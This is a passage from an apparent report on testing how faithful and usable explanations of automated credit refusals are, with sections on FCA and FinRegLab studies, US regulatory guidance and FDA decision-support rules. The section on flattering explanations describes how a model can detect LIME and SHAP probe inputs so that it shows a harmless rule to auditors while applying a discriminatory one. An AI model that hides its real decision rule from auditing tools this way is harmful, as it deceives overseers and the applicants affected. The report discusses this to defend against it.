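COMP = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*[−*R*])

Here a high figure is good, because it means the score depended on them.

Infidelity is a test for attributions, which give every factor a number. The analyst makes many changes *I* to the application and compares the fall in the score that the attribution φ predicts with the fall that occurs:

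INFD = E[(φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²]

E is the average over all the changes, and φ·*I* is the sum of each factor's number multiplied by the change in that factor. A low figure is good.

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 if an applicant's file shows a missed payment, a bankruptcy or both, and 0.1 otherwise. The applicant has both, and her letter names only the missed payment. The missed payment alone still gives a score of 0.9, so the sufficiency loss is 0, a perfect result. Removing it also leaves the score at 0.9, because the bankruptcy is still there, so the comprehensiveness drop is 0 and the letter is worthless by that test. If the model needed both to reach 0.9, the same letter would have the worst possible sufficiency loss, 0.8, and the best possible comprehensiveness drop, also 0.8.

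Infidelity depends on which changes to the input the analyst tries. If she removes one flag at a time from the either-flag model, the score never moves, so the best attribution gives both flags zero. If she removes both together, the score falls by 0.8, and any two attributions that add up to 0.8 are perfect.

Shanklin and colleagues prove the conflict with a model that has four factors, A to D, and scores the applicant 20. They compare three attributions, each of which would put a different pair of factors in a letter that gives two reasons.

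| Two largest factors | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The winner differs from test to test. Switching on a factor never lowers this model's score, so constraining a model to be monotonic would not remove the conflict.

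### Deciding what the letter claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that looking for the most accurate test and dropping the others misunderstands the disagreement. They rewrite eight published tests in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. All eight check an explanation against the model's scores, but they rely on different interpretations of what the explanation claims. The lender therefore has to decide what its explanation claims before choosing a test.

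This could let a lender pick whichever claim its letters already satisfy. Shanklin and colleagues answer that the choice must be justified by what the explanation is for, the rules that govern it and the purposes behind those rules. They apply this to the reference and to the treatment of interactions in refusal letters, but leave the scoring rule for later work.

The US rules suggest that a refusal letter should be read as claiming that the decision depended on the stated reasons, since Regulation B's commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason. In the either-flag model, a letter that named only the missed payment would pass a sufficiency test while omitting a bankruptcy that mattered just as much. An applicant who got the missed payment removed from her file would still be refused. A comprehensiveness test would detect the omission, provided the lender neutralises factors by replacing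 their values with those of applicants who just passed.

Comprehensiveness also has two gaps. A letter could score well by naming every factor, so the lender should compare its score only with those of lists of the same length. And when a model needs both flags to reach its decision, a letter that names only one gets a full score even though the other belongs there just as much, so the lender needs a separate check for omissions.

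### The FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested commercial tools on real credit data. The two Stanford professors worked with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, and knew of no other independent public evaluation of this kind. Seven companies that sell tools for examining models took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four open-source tools, two versions of SHAP and two of LIME.

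The tools had to explain four credit card underwriting models that the researchers trained on credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. These were a logistic regression, a small neural network, a set of boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The researchers took 3,000 applicants for whom the boosted trees predicted more than a 10 per cent chance of default, and treated them as refused. Each tool identified the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal.

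Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the nearest-neighbour test, they looked for the other applicant whose values on the four named inputs were closest to the refused applicant's. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. This test resembles sufficiency, but it uses real applicants instead of altered applications. In the perturbation test, which is closer to comprehensiveness, they moved the four inputs in a favourable direction and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They ran both tests on four randomly chosen inputs for comparison. They also perturbed the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones.

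The table gives the average results. Changes in risk are in percentage points.

| Source of the four reasons | Complex models: neighbours approved | Complex models: change in risk | Logistic regression: neighbours approved | Logistic regression: change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values (4 tools) | 4% | −4 | 9% | −7 |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 | 18% | −12 |
| Random inputs | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 |

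On the complex models, LIME did little better than chance, and changing the inputs it identified slightly raised the average risk. It did much better on the logistic regression, perhaps because LIME approximates every model with a linear one.

Two other tools used SHAP but ranked the inputs by the absolute size of their SHAP values, so an input that helped the applicant can appear among the reasons for refusing her. On the complex models, 15 and 24 per cent of these tools' neighbours were people the model would approve. A lender that asked its vendor only whether the tool used SHAP would not learn how it ranked the inputs.

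A tool could pass the nearest-neighbour test by naming an input that the model ignores, such as recent applications for credit, if people with many applications usually have other problems that lead to refusal. The letter would then give a false reason. The perturbation test would expose the error, since changing an ignored input never moves the score. A lender should therefore require a tool to pass both tests.

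Passing both tests doesn't mean that four reasons account for much of a refusal. With the best tool, improving all four inputs brought only 15 per cent of refused applicants below the cut-off on the complex models. Many applicants were far above the cut-off, and each of the several hundred inputs has a small effect. On models that four companies supplied, the share ranged from 11 to 38 per cent.

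Blattner and Spiess also asked companies to propose changes, preferably no more than four, that could get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies proposed an average of 8 changes per person, and these got 80 per cent of applicants approved. For the large neural network, they proposed an average of 137 changes and got 27 per cent approved. The most successful tool on that network got 73 per cent approved, but it proposed 538 changes per person, which is too many to list in a letter.

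These results are good evidence about which tools find inputs that matter, but not about the finished reasons. The researchers could not test how companies turn inputs into reason codes because the data provider hid the names of some inputs. The true reasons are also unknown, so the tests can show that one tool is better than another, or better than chance, but not that any tool is right.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview of the project, adds that no tool was best at every regulatory task, so a lender that already uses a tool to look for discrimination can't assume the same tool will also explain refusals well.

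### When tools and models disagree

Even the better tools in the evaluation often selected different inputs. For the same applicant and the same complex model, two tools that used the largest positive SHAP values had an average of 1.8 out of 4 inputs in common, and two LIME tools had an average of 0.3. On the logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 for the SHAP tools and 1.1 for the LIME tools.

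Some of this disagreement is about detail. One tool might name 30-day mortgage delinquencies where another names 60-day ones, but the reason given in a letter would probably be "mortgage delinquency" in both cases. Blattner and Spiess conclude that grouping related inputs resolves most of the disagreement among good tools, but their figures support this only for the broadest groups. When they sorted the inputs into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance and credit utilisation, agreement on the complex models rose from 1.8 to about 2.3. It reached 3.1 only when they sorted the inputs by loan product into four categories, which would produce very vague reasons such as "credit card".

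Changing the model has a larger effect. With the same SHAP tools and the same refusals, only 30 per cent of the reasons matched between the boosted trees and the large neural network, and 3 per cent matched between the boosted trees and the small neural network.

Even so, all of the reasons may be true. Suppose everyone with high card utilisation in a lender's data also has a high card balance. One model could use only utilisation and another only the balance, and both could refuse the same people with the same accuracy. "High utilisation" would be a true reason only for the first model's refusals. Researchers call the existence of many equally accurate models multiplicity. Because of it, a lender's choice of model partly determines the reasons its applicants get, and retraining the model can change the reasons for someone whose circumstances haven't changed.

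US law sets a workable standard by requiring the stated reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored. The letter to the applicant must be accurate for the model in use on the day of the decision, even if another model might have used different factors. But the applicant should not take the stated reasons as facts about what causes people to default.

### Explanations chosen or built to flatter

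A lender could exploit these choices by trying several defensible methods and using whichever one keeps an embarrassing factor out of its letters. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail to serve their legal purpose when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. The lender picks the model, the method and the reference, and the applicant sees only the result. There is no single true explanation to check the lender's against.

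A lender could also build a model to deceive the explanation tool. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to deceive LIME and SHAP, which run the model on artificial cases. A dishonest lender can train a detector to recognise those cases. The system then applies a discriminatory rule to real applicants and a harmless one to the artificial cases, so the explanation describes the harmless rule. In 2021 they showed that a lender can also manipulate counterfactual explanations, by training a model whose advice changes sharply after a tiny change in the application.

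These results are a strong reason not to rely on letters to police a dishonest lender, but a weaker reason not to rely on an examiner who can run the model. The nearest-neighbour test uses only real applications, so detecting artificial ones would not help the lender pass it. An examiner can also require the lender to commit to its method, reference and groups before it sees any results, and to record every later change.

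### Impossibility results and their conditions

Some limits apply to honest lenders as well. Fokkema and colleagues proved in 2023 that no attribution method can, for every model, both point applicants to a change that would help them and vary smoothly from one applicant to the next. Suppose a lender approves loans below $10,000, where little is at stake, and above $20,000, where it takes collateral, but refuses those in between. An applicant refused $12,000 should ask for less, and one refused $18,000 should ask for more. The advice must reverse somewhere between those amounts, so an attribution that changes smoothly must pass through zero. An applicant at that point would be told that the amount did not matter.

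The theorem holds when people can make only limited changes and the method has to work for any model. A lender can avoid the conflict in this example by offering both options, or by using a model in which a larger loan always counts the same way.

Günther and colleagues (2025) show more broadly that common explanation methods are not informative about sufficiently complex models. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which model the lender might be using. A counterfactual, for example, shows that one altered application would pass, but if the model could have any shape, it might reject every other similar application.

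The sequel, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), identifies conditions under which explanations become informative. In its example, a refused applicant aged 32, with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, learns that she would have been approved with $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again at 34. She is assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also pass, and that the advice still holds if her other details, such as her age, change slightly. She might also assume that similar applicants would get the same advice.

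Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if and only if at least one of two regions exists. The first is a region around the counterfactual in which the model approves everyone. The second is a region around the applicant in which the model refuses everyone but would approve each of them after the same change. These regions can be tiny, so an explanation can meet the condition and still be useless to an applicant whose details change slightly, such as someone about to turn 33.

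SHAP values become informative if they stay nearly constant among similar people, but even then they can mislead. In an example about heart disease, the SHAP values for age were higher among older patients. But when the researchers raised one patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. The SHAP values for the patient's other features had also changed.

A plot of SHAP values shows what changing one feature would do only if the model is additive, meaning each feature's effect is independent of the others. The paper gives a way to check how close a model comes to being additive among similar people. If each of the *d* SHAP values has an average variance of at most ε when its own feature is fixed, then some additive model matches the original with a mean squared error of at most *d*²ε. This guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. With ten features and an ε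 of 0.001, it allows a typical error of up to about 0.3, which is far too large for a probability of default, though the real error may be much smaller.

These results all concern what an applicant can infer from an explanation alone, or what a method can guarantee for every model. The lender has a specific model and can run it, so it can establish with certainty that the model scored a factor, or that a certain altered application would have passed. But the lender can't assume that the applicant can work out anything more from the letter.

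### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies an explanation should also say what the recipient can conclude from it. Their Explanation Card attaches this information to the explanation. One example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data and tells a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. The card then adds three things:

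- The advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference.
- Changes in other details, such as a new job or more dependants, may alter the decision.
- Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings, get the same refusal and the same advice.

A lender can read such limits directly from a decision tree, because each branch covers a definite range of applicants. With a neural network, the lender would have to search for a range in which every applicant passes, and testing a thousand applications within that range would not prove that all the others pass.

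The SHAP card, written for a doctor, plots the values for the 50 most similar patients. Two more lines show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the analyst varies one feature. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to judge what a change in that feature would do.

The proposal rightly gives the work of interpretation to the party that has the model. But nobody has yet tested the cards on users, and an applicant might well be puzzled by advice not to open a checking account. The proposal's most immediate use may be as a lender's internal rule that no letter may include advice until someone has checked how far the advice holds.

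### What US bank regulators expect

Banks already have a process for checking models, called model risk management. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks generally validate a model before first using it, monitor it afterwards and document both. It also calls for "effective challenge", critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get things changed. Where a model's theory is hard to assess, validators may use interpretability measures or comparisons with other models. A bank that buys a model should still validate it, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

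The guidance is not binding. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and says that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, though illegal or unsafe practices still can. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, so it applies to a neural network that scores loans. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and announced a planned request for information about banks' use of AI.

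On 4 November 2026, following a recent executive order, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework as a tool for evaluating banks' normal business activities. The law firm Morrison Foerster includes credit decisions among these in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Examiners should look harder at uses with more serious consequences or less human oversight, but should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. The framework supplements model risk management and sets no new expectations for banks, but Schroeder reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) that banks usually follow such guidance closely.

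None of this sets a threshold for how accurate a lender's refusal reasons must be. The April guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a false reason may cost the bank little while misleading thousands of people. In a 2022 circular, since withdrawn, the CFPB told lenders to validate methods that explain a model by approximating it. The legal basis for testing is now the commentary's accuracy requirement. The model-risk guidance is still useful for organising the work, including for lenders that are not banks.

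### An acceptance procedure

The procedure below is for a lender that uses Baseline Shapley on ten groups of inputs, with a reference drawn from applicants who narrowly passed. The pass marks are suggested starting points, since neither the regulators nor the researchers provide any.

#### Tests before use

The lender first writes down what it claims in its letters. A suitable claim is that the model scored every named factor, that each one counted against the applicant, that correcting a different list of the same length would not have lowered her risk much more than correcting this one, and that correcting any one omitted factor alone would not have reversed the refusal.

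It then runs the tool on artificial models whose reasons it knows. One should be a plain scorecard, where subtraction gives the right answer. Others should include a penalty that applies only when two factors are both present, a penalty that applies when either of two factors is present, and an input that the model ignores. The tool fails if it ever names the ignored input as a reason.

Next, the lender applies the tool to a few thousand past refusals and repeats the nearest-neighbour and perturbation tests from the FinRegLab evaluation. The inputs it picks should clearly do better than both random and closely correlated inputs. The lender also draws a fresh sample of applicants who narrowly passed and counts how many letters change. Someone who did not build the tool should run these tests and have the authority to reject it.

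#### Checks on letters

Baseline Shapley runs the model on every combination of the applicant's and the reference's values, so its runs already include the result of correcting any factor or list of factors. The lender can therefore check every letter automatically without running the model again.

| Check | When | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting each named factor lowers the risk in at least one combination | Every letter | No exceptions | Hold the letter and look for others with the same fault |
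| Correcting the named factors together lowers the log-odds nearly as much as the best list of the same length | Every letter | At least 90% of the best list's fall | An analyst reviews the reasons |
| No omitted factor would reverse the refusal if corrected alone | Every letter | No exceptions | Add the factor |
| A fresh sample of near-pass applicants gives the same reasons | Before use and after retraining | At least 95% of letters | Use a larger reference group |
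| The wording matches the applicant's file and the current code table | 300 sampled letters each quarter | No errors | Stop using the affected code and correct past letters |

The letter to Shanklin and colleagues' four-factor applicant would fail two of these checks. Correcting the two reasons it gives achieves only 79 per cent of the fall achieved by correcting the best pair, so the letter would go to an analyst. It also omits card utilisation, which would have reversed the refusal if corrected alone.

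People have to carry out the last check in the table, because nobody can tell from the model's output whether someone used the wrong code or a loan officer refused the applicant for another reason. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, a random sample of 300 letters would contain no errors only about 5 per cent of the time, so a clean sample is good evidence that the rate is lower. But even at 1 per cent, a lender that refuses 50,000 people a year would send 500 wrong letters. Such a lender should take extra samples of overridden decisions and rarely used codes, because a random sample might include few of them.

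#### The record

An applicant may dispute a letter months later, after the lender has retrained its model. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant. To reproduce the explanation as well as the decision, the lender needs to keep:

- the inputs exactly as the model received them, and where each came from
- the version of the model, its output and the cut-off
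- the reference values and the groups of inputs
- the version and settings of the explanation tool, including the starting value for any random sampling, and the contributions it calculated
- the code table and the letter as sent
- the stage at which the application failed, with the notes of anyone who changed the result.

The lender should test the record by having someone rebuild a few old letters from it. If a vendor runs the model, the contract has to guarantee that the old version stays available, because a later version might produce different reasons for the same applicant.

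## Testing whether the recipient can use the explanation

A refusal letter can pass every check in the lender's acceptance procedure and still be useless to the applicant. To use it, she has to understand the reasons, compare them with what she knows about herself, notice if a figure is wrong or a rule makes no sense, and then act.

A true but incomplete letter can cost the recipient money. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of explanations for denied requests, describes a benefits applicant who has three disqualifying problems but learns of only one. She may fix it, reapply and be refused again. The paper recommends naming every reason or saying that more than one applies. Its test readers were language models, so evidence about people has to come from other studies.

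### Four outcomes that studies confuse

Suppose again that the lender recorded the woman's income as £1,000 a month too low, and gave low income as a reason for refusing her. Researchers could measure four different things:

- Satisfaction: she finds the letter clear or helpful.
- Comprehension: she can say that low income counted against her.
- Error detection: she notices that the lender has the wrong figure.
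- Successful challenge: she gets the lender to correct the figure and reconsider.

A recipient who understands an explanation may still be unable to use it to find an error. If a decision used the wrong income figure for an applicant and the reason reads only "income insufficient", she may understand it perfectly and never discover the mistake, because she has no figure to compare with her payslip.

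Some studies measure only which explanation people prefer. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants read about Cora, whose bank had refused her a loan of $14,318. One explanation told her that the bank would have refused her even if she had asked for $1,397, and the other added that this was because she was 57. Participants were asked which was more useful to the customer, but their answers don't show what Cora would do after reading either one. Preference can mislead professionals too. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that people acting as loan officers undervalued explanations that made their decisions more accurate.

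A payslip can often settle whether an input is wrong, but a bad rule is harder to detect. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that when an explanation conflicts with someone's sense of how decisions should work, the conflict shows at most that the model makes errors somewhere, as most models do. An applicant who learns that larger savings lowered her score has a good reason to ask for a review, but she hasn't shown that the lender was wrong to refuse her.

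*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that the information a person receives gives her only a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and that she also needs legal rights. In practice, she also needs an employee who reads her challenge and has the authority to change the result.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

The best evidence on error detection comes from an experiment that the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published in February 2025. For *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online and randomly gave each of them one of four kinds of explanation for credit card decisions.

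Participants imagined they were the applicant. They read a profile, which they had to assume was true, and a message from the lender with its decision and explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know, and they earned money for correct answers. Everyone judged the same five cases, which the researchers built with a simple decision tree that predicted missed payments from real credit files.

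The tree was right in two cases, one approval and one refusal. In the wrong-data case, the lender's message listed a debt collection account that was not in the applicant's profile. The other two refusals came from flawed logic. In one, the tree relied solely on one debt collection account, although the applicant earned £180,000 and was using only 11 per cent of her credit limit. In the other, it ignored an income of £280,000.

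The four explanations differed in what the lender disclosed:

- The full data list gave all six facts available to the algorithm, whether or not it had used them, with the source of each and the average for past applicants.
- The list of factors used gave only the facts that the algorithm had considered, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt.
- The combined version added sources and averages to the list of factors used.
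- The last version added the exact rule, such as that the lender rejects anyone with a debt collection account in the past 24 months.

The table shows the share of correct judgements with the full data list, and the difference from that share, in percentage points, for each of the other explanations. Every difference of two points or more was statistically significant.

| Case | Full data list | Factors used | Combined | Combined with rule |
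|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal from wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal from one factor alone | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

#### Why the full list helped with one error and hindered another

In the wrong-data case, the list of factors used had one row, the false debt collection account, while the full list had six. Belton and colleagues suggest that simple errors are easier to spot when there is less to review. They add that the advantage might reverse for a model that uses many factors, because the list of factors used would also be long.

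To spot flawed logic, readers have to think about what information the algorithm should have used. The full list showed the £180,000 income beside the past applicants' average of £43,166. The other explanations left income out, so readers had to find it in the profile. Belton and colleagues also propose that when people see how an algorithm works, they start checking whether it followed its own logic and stop asking whether that logic is sound.

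The exact rule provides the cleanest evidence for this, because the two combined versions differ only in whether they include it. Adding the rule reduced correct judgements by 12 points when the tree relied on one factor, by 5 when it ignored income and by 2 when the data were wrong.

Both hypotheses remain speculative, since the researchers did not design the experiment to test them. Another possibility is that a warning in one of the messages led people to suspect that the algorithm had ignored something. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) shows that only the full data list came with a warning that the algorithm does not always consider all the information.

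#### Giving the right reason for a challenge

The lender wrote in every message that it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a "valid, appropriate reason". Participants who challenged a decision chose their reason from a list, so the FCA data show how many would have objected to the actual error.

In the wrong-data case, 69 per cent of challengers with the full list chose the right reason, against 80 per cent of those who saw only the factors used. Multiplying these figures by the share of each group that challenged at all shows that about 64 per cent of people with the full list challenged for the right reason, against about 75 per cent of those with only the factors used. By this stricter measure, the full list did worse by 11 points instead of 2. In the ignored-income case the full list did better, with about 31 per cent of people challenging for the right reason, against about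 16 per cent of those with only the factors used.

Few people identified overreliance on one factor. Most chose "not considering" important information instead, which was also true of that case.

#### More confident and less accurate

In the three groups that learned more about the algorithm, 76 to 78 per cent of people felt confident about disagreeing with a decision, compared with 72 per cent of those with the full data list. The share who felt they had enough information was also 12 to 16 percentage points higher in these three groups, but their judgements were worse on average. Belton and colleagues think seeing the logic let people "figure out" the decision for themselves, which made them feel able to assess it.

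The result shows that confidence is a bad way to choose between notices, but it doesn't quite show that people overestimated their own accuracy. The confidence question was how people would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong", and someone may be ready to object to a wrong decision but still fail to recognise one.

Comprehension would also have been a poor test. The same three groups were 16 to 18 points better at identifying the factor that mattered most. On another question, only 46 per cent of people with the full list understood that the tool flagged risky applications for a person to review. The share was 12 points lower with the exact rule, perhaps because the rule ended with an instruction to reject the application.

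#### Limits of an imagined application

The task was easier than real life. The true facts were on the screen, whereas a real applicant has to remember them or find her records. Participants knew that the algorithm could make errors, and three of the five decisions contained one. Nobody had to write to a lender or wait for an answer, so the experiment did not measure whether a challenge would succeed.

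The "correct" answers in the flawed-logic cases are also debatable. They came from the researchers' predictions of missed payments, but a lender might reasonably refuse someone earning £280,000 who had paid late and was using 80 per cent of her limit. Both sound decisions were easy to judge, so the experiment can't show whether a full data list leads people to challenge sound refusals in closer cases. Every group received an explanation, so it also can't show how much any of the four explanations helped.

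A US lender could not send the full data list alone, because the list does not identify the principal reasons. It could send the reasons first and the full list on a second page. No participant saw that arrangement, since even the combined version omitted the facts the algorithm had not used.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked GDPR specialists to judge explanations of a loan refusal from the position of the bank's legal adviser. They contacted about thirty experts and obtained nine usable questionnaires and six interviews.

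Every participant saw a SHAP chart of how the model worked in general. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart, counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from a method called LORE. One LORE rule explains the refusal and the other describes how to get approval.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They thought the general chart was unsuitable for contesting a decision because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. A small majority thought DiCE would help her contest the refusal, but most did not think it would let her check whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert wrote that it "seems great to make a customer happy" but did not help with assessing discrimination. The experts were divided on the individual SHAP chart and on LORE.

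Several experts wanted plain text alongside the charts, and some wanted a justification for how the bank weighed the factors, which the tools do not produce. State and colleagues conclude that an explanation's compliance with the GDPR depends heavily on whether people can use it to exercise their rights. This fits the EU Court of Justice's emphasis on people being able to understand and challenge decisions.

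Only four people assessed LORE and six assessed DiCE, too few to rank the methods. No customers took part, so the study records what lawyers expect customers to manage. Its most useful finding is that even specialists struggled to read the tools' output, which is a reason not to paste it into a letter.

### Trials with realistic letters

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested what people do after reading a denial letter in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. They chose courses for each student to take before reapplying, and tried to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The algorithm behind the letters had no information about when the courses ran, just as a lender may not know that childcare prevents an applicant from working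 more hours.

Letters with simple reason codes led to about as many acceptances as letters with a counterfactual. When the timetable made the counterfactual's advice slow to follow, reason codes led to earlier acceptances. Adding the relative importance of each factor did not improve on simple reason codes. Offering two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate, but under such a timetable students were still accepted later than with reason codes. In all three experiments, participants liked reason codes least.

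The study supports sending principal reasons even where a counterfactual seems friendlier. However, the participants were planning for someone else, and choosing courses is easier than raising one's income. The study also suggests that lenders who add advice should offer more than one option.

Public agencies have tested real notices. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Nevada DETR Case Study* (2024) compared the letter that Nevada's employment department sent to claimants with three rewrites, using a randomised online trial and in-person interviews. The first rewrite used plain language, the second added better design, and the third also added a friendly tone. The rewrite that used only plain language performed best. The US Department of Labor worked with Rhode Island on a notice denying unemployment benefits, and filmed a participant trying to interpret it. They began by listing what the law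 required the notice to contain, which prevents a team from cutting a required statement when simplifying the text.

### A plan for testing a notice

The FCA requires firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes for consumers. A lender can begin with interviews, as the CFPB did for the payment notices in its *Disclosure Testing Report*. A contractor interviewed consumers in two rounds and revised the drafts in between. Interviews are an inexpensive way to find confusing words, but the lender then needs a randomised trial to establish whether the revised letter works better.

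#### Seeded errors

The lender should write test cases in which it knows what, if anything, is wrong. One could contain a mistyped income, and another could include somebody else's missed payment. In a third, the decision could follow a bad rule, such as ignoring a large income. A fourth should contain an error in a factor that the letter doesn't name, to test whether participants use the instructions for checking their file. Most cases should contain no error, and some of these should be narrow refusals, so that participants don't learn to challenge everything.

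Participants should get a payslip, a card statement and a credit report instead of a ready-made profile. They should also write the dispute themselves, because a list of reasons would show them the possible answers. The sample should include people whom lenders have recently refused and people who read English with difficulty.

#### Comparison groups

Testing four groups of recipients would answer the main questions. One group would get a bare refusal, one the current letter, one the proposed letter, and one the proposed letter with a full data list on a second page. Each version should make only one change to the previous one, so that the lender can tell which change made the difference.

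The FCA planned for 2,215 people in each group to detect a difference of five points. For a single comparison, about 400 in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent.

#### A measure that matches the legal purpose

| Purpose | Participant's task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors (US notices) | Find the wrong entry and write a dispute | Share whose dispute identifies the error |
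| Improve a later application (US notices) | Decide what to change | Share whose plan leads to approval when the lender reruns the model |
| Understand and contest an automated decision (GDPR) | State which data the lender used and how, then object | Share who do both correctly |
| Understand the technology's role (AI Act, Colorado) | Say what the system did and what a person did | Share who describe both correctly |

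The US notice is also meant to deter discrimination, and a reader test can't measure whether it does. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the notice can deter discrimination only if the reasons are faithful, because otherwise a lender could hide a discriminatory reason behind a harmless one. The lender has to test whether the reasons are faithful on the model.

#### Results that should block a notice

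The numbers here are suggestions. A lender should not use a notice if any of these things happens:

- Fewer than 70 per cent of readers identify a wrong input in a factor that the letter names. The FCA's participants managed roughly 64 to 75 per cent in an easier task.
- Readers identify clearly fewer wrong inputs than with the current letter.
- More than 10 per cent misread the direction of a reason, or choose a step that would lower their score.

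A notice that fails the test should not be used just because recipients are satisfied with it. A rise in mistaken challenges need not rule a notice out, because a reviewer can usually dismiss a weak challenge quickly, while a missed error can lead to someone being denied a loan.

A lender can't rely on applicants to find bad rules in its model. Even with the FCA's best explanation, only about half of the participants challenged the refusal that ignored income. The lender should reject a letter that makes such rules harder to spot, but the people who validate the model are still responsible for finding them.

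After launch, the lender should count how many people dispute a refusal, how many disputes reveal an error and how many lead to a new decision. Few disputes could mean that the files are accurate or that nobody noticed the mistakes. To tell which, the lender has to check a random sample of refused applications for errors and count how many of the affected applicants disputed the refusal.

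## Explaining medical recommendations and refusals of cover

A loan applicant gets a letter of explanation after the lender has decided, but a clinician may need an explanation before deciding, to judge whether a tool's recommendation suits her patient. The patient may need a different explanation later, if an insurer refuses to pay for the treatment. The clinician can compare the recommendation with her own examination, but she may have only a few minutes. The patient has to find out whether the insurer applied the right coverage rule to the right facts, sometimes with only a day or two to appeal.

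### Showing a clinician the basis of a recommendation

#### The FDA's test

In the United States, what a developer explains to clinicians can affect whether its software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but in 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency last revised on 29 January, sets out four conditions for the exclusion. The software must meet all of them:

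- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and does not replace or direct that judgement.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

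To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The description should cover the data and the results of validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the tool was tested on people like their patients. The output should show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected values. The recommendations apply no matter how complex or secret the software is. They do not require an inherently interpretable model, and developers may use another approach if it enables the same review.

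One of the FDA's examples is a tool that lists treatment options for kidney failure by applying clinical guidelines. It identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and notes whether any expected information was missing from the patient's record. A doctor could use this to find a mistake. If the tool matched the patient to an option because of an old test result, the doctor would see the result and could replace it.

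The FDA does not think a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency. It does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event within 24 hours. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which grows when people have no time to consider anything else. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA moved this time limit from the third condition to the fourth but still has not defined "time-critical". The move makes sense because the problem with urgent decisions is the lack of time for review.

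The FDA's test mostly concerns what the developer makes available. The agency says some developers may need to test usability, but it does not generally ask for proof that clinicians review the basis for a recommendation or catch errors when they do. Some software is a device however well its output is explained, including software that reads chest X-rays and software that makes recommendations directly to patients.

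#### Health-record software and model cards

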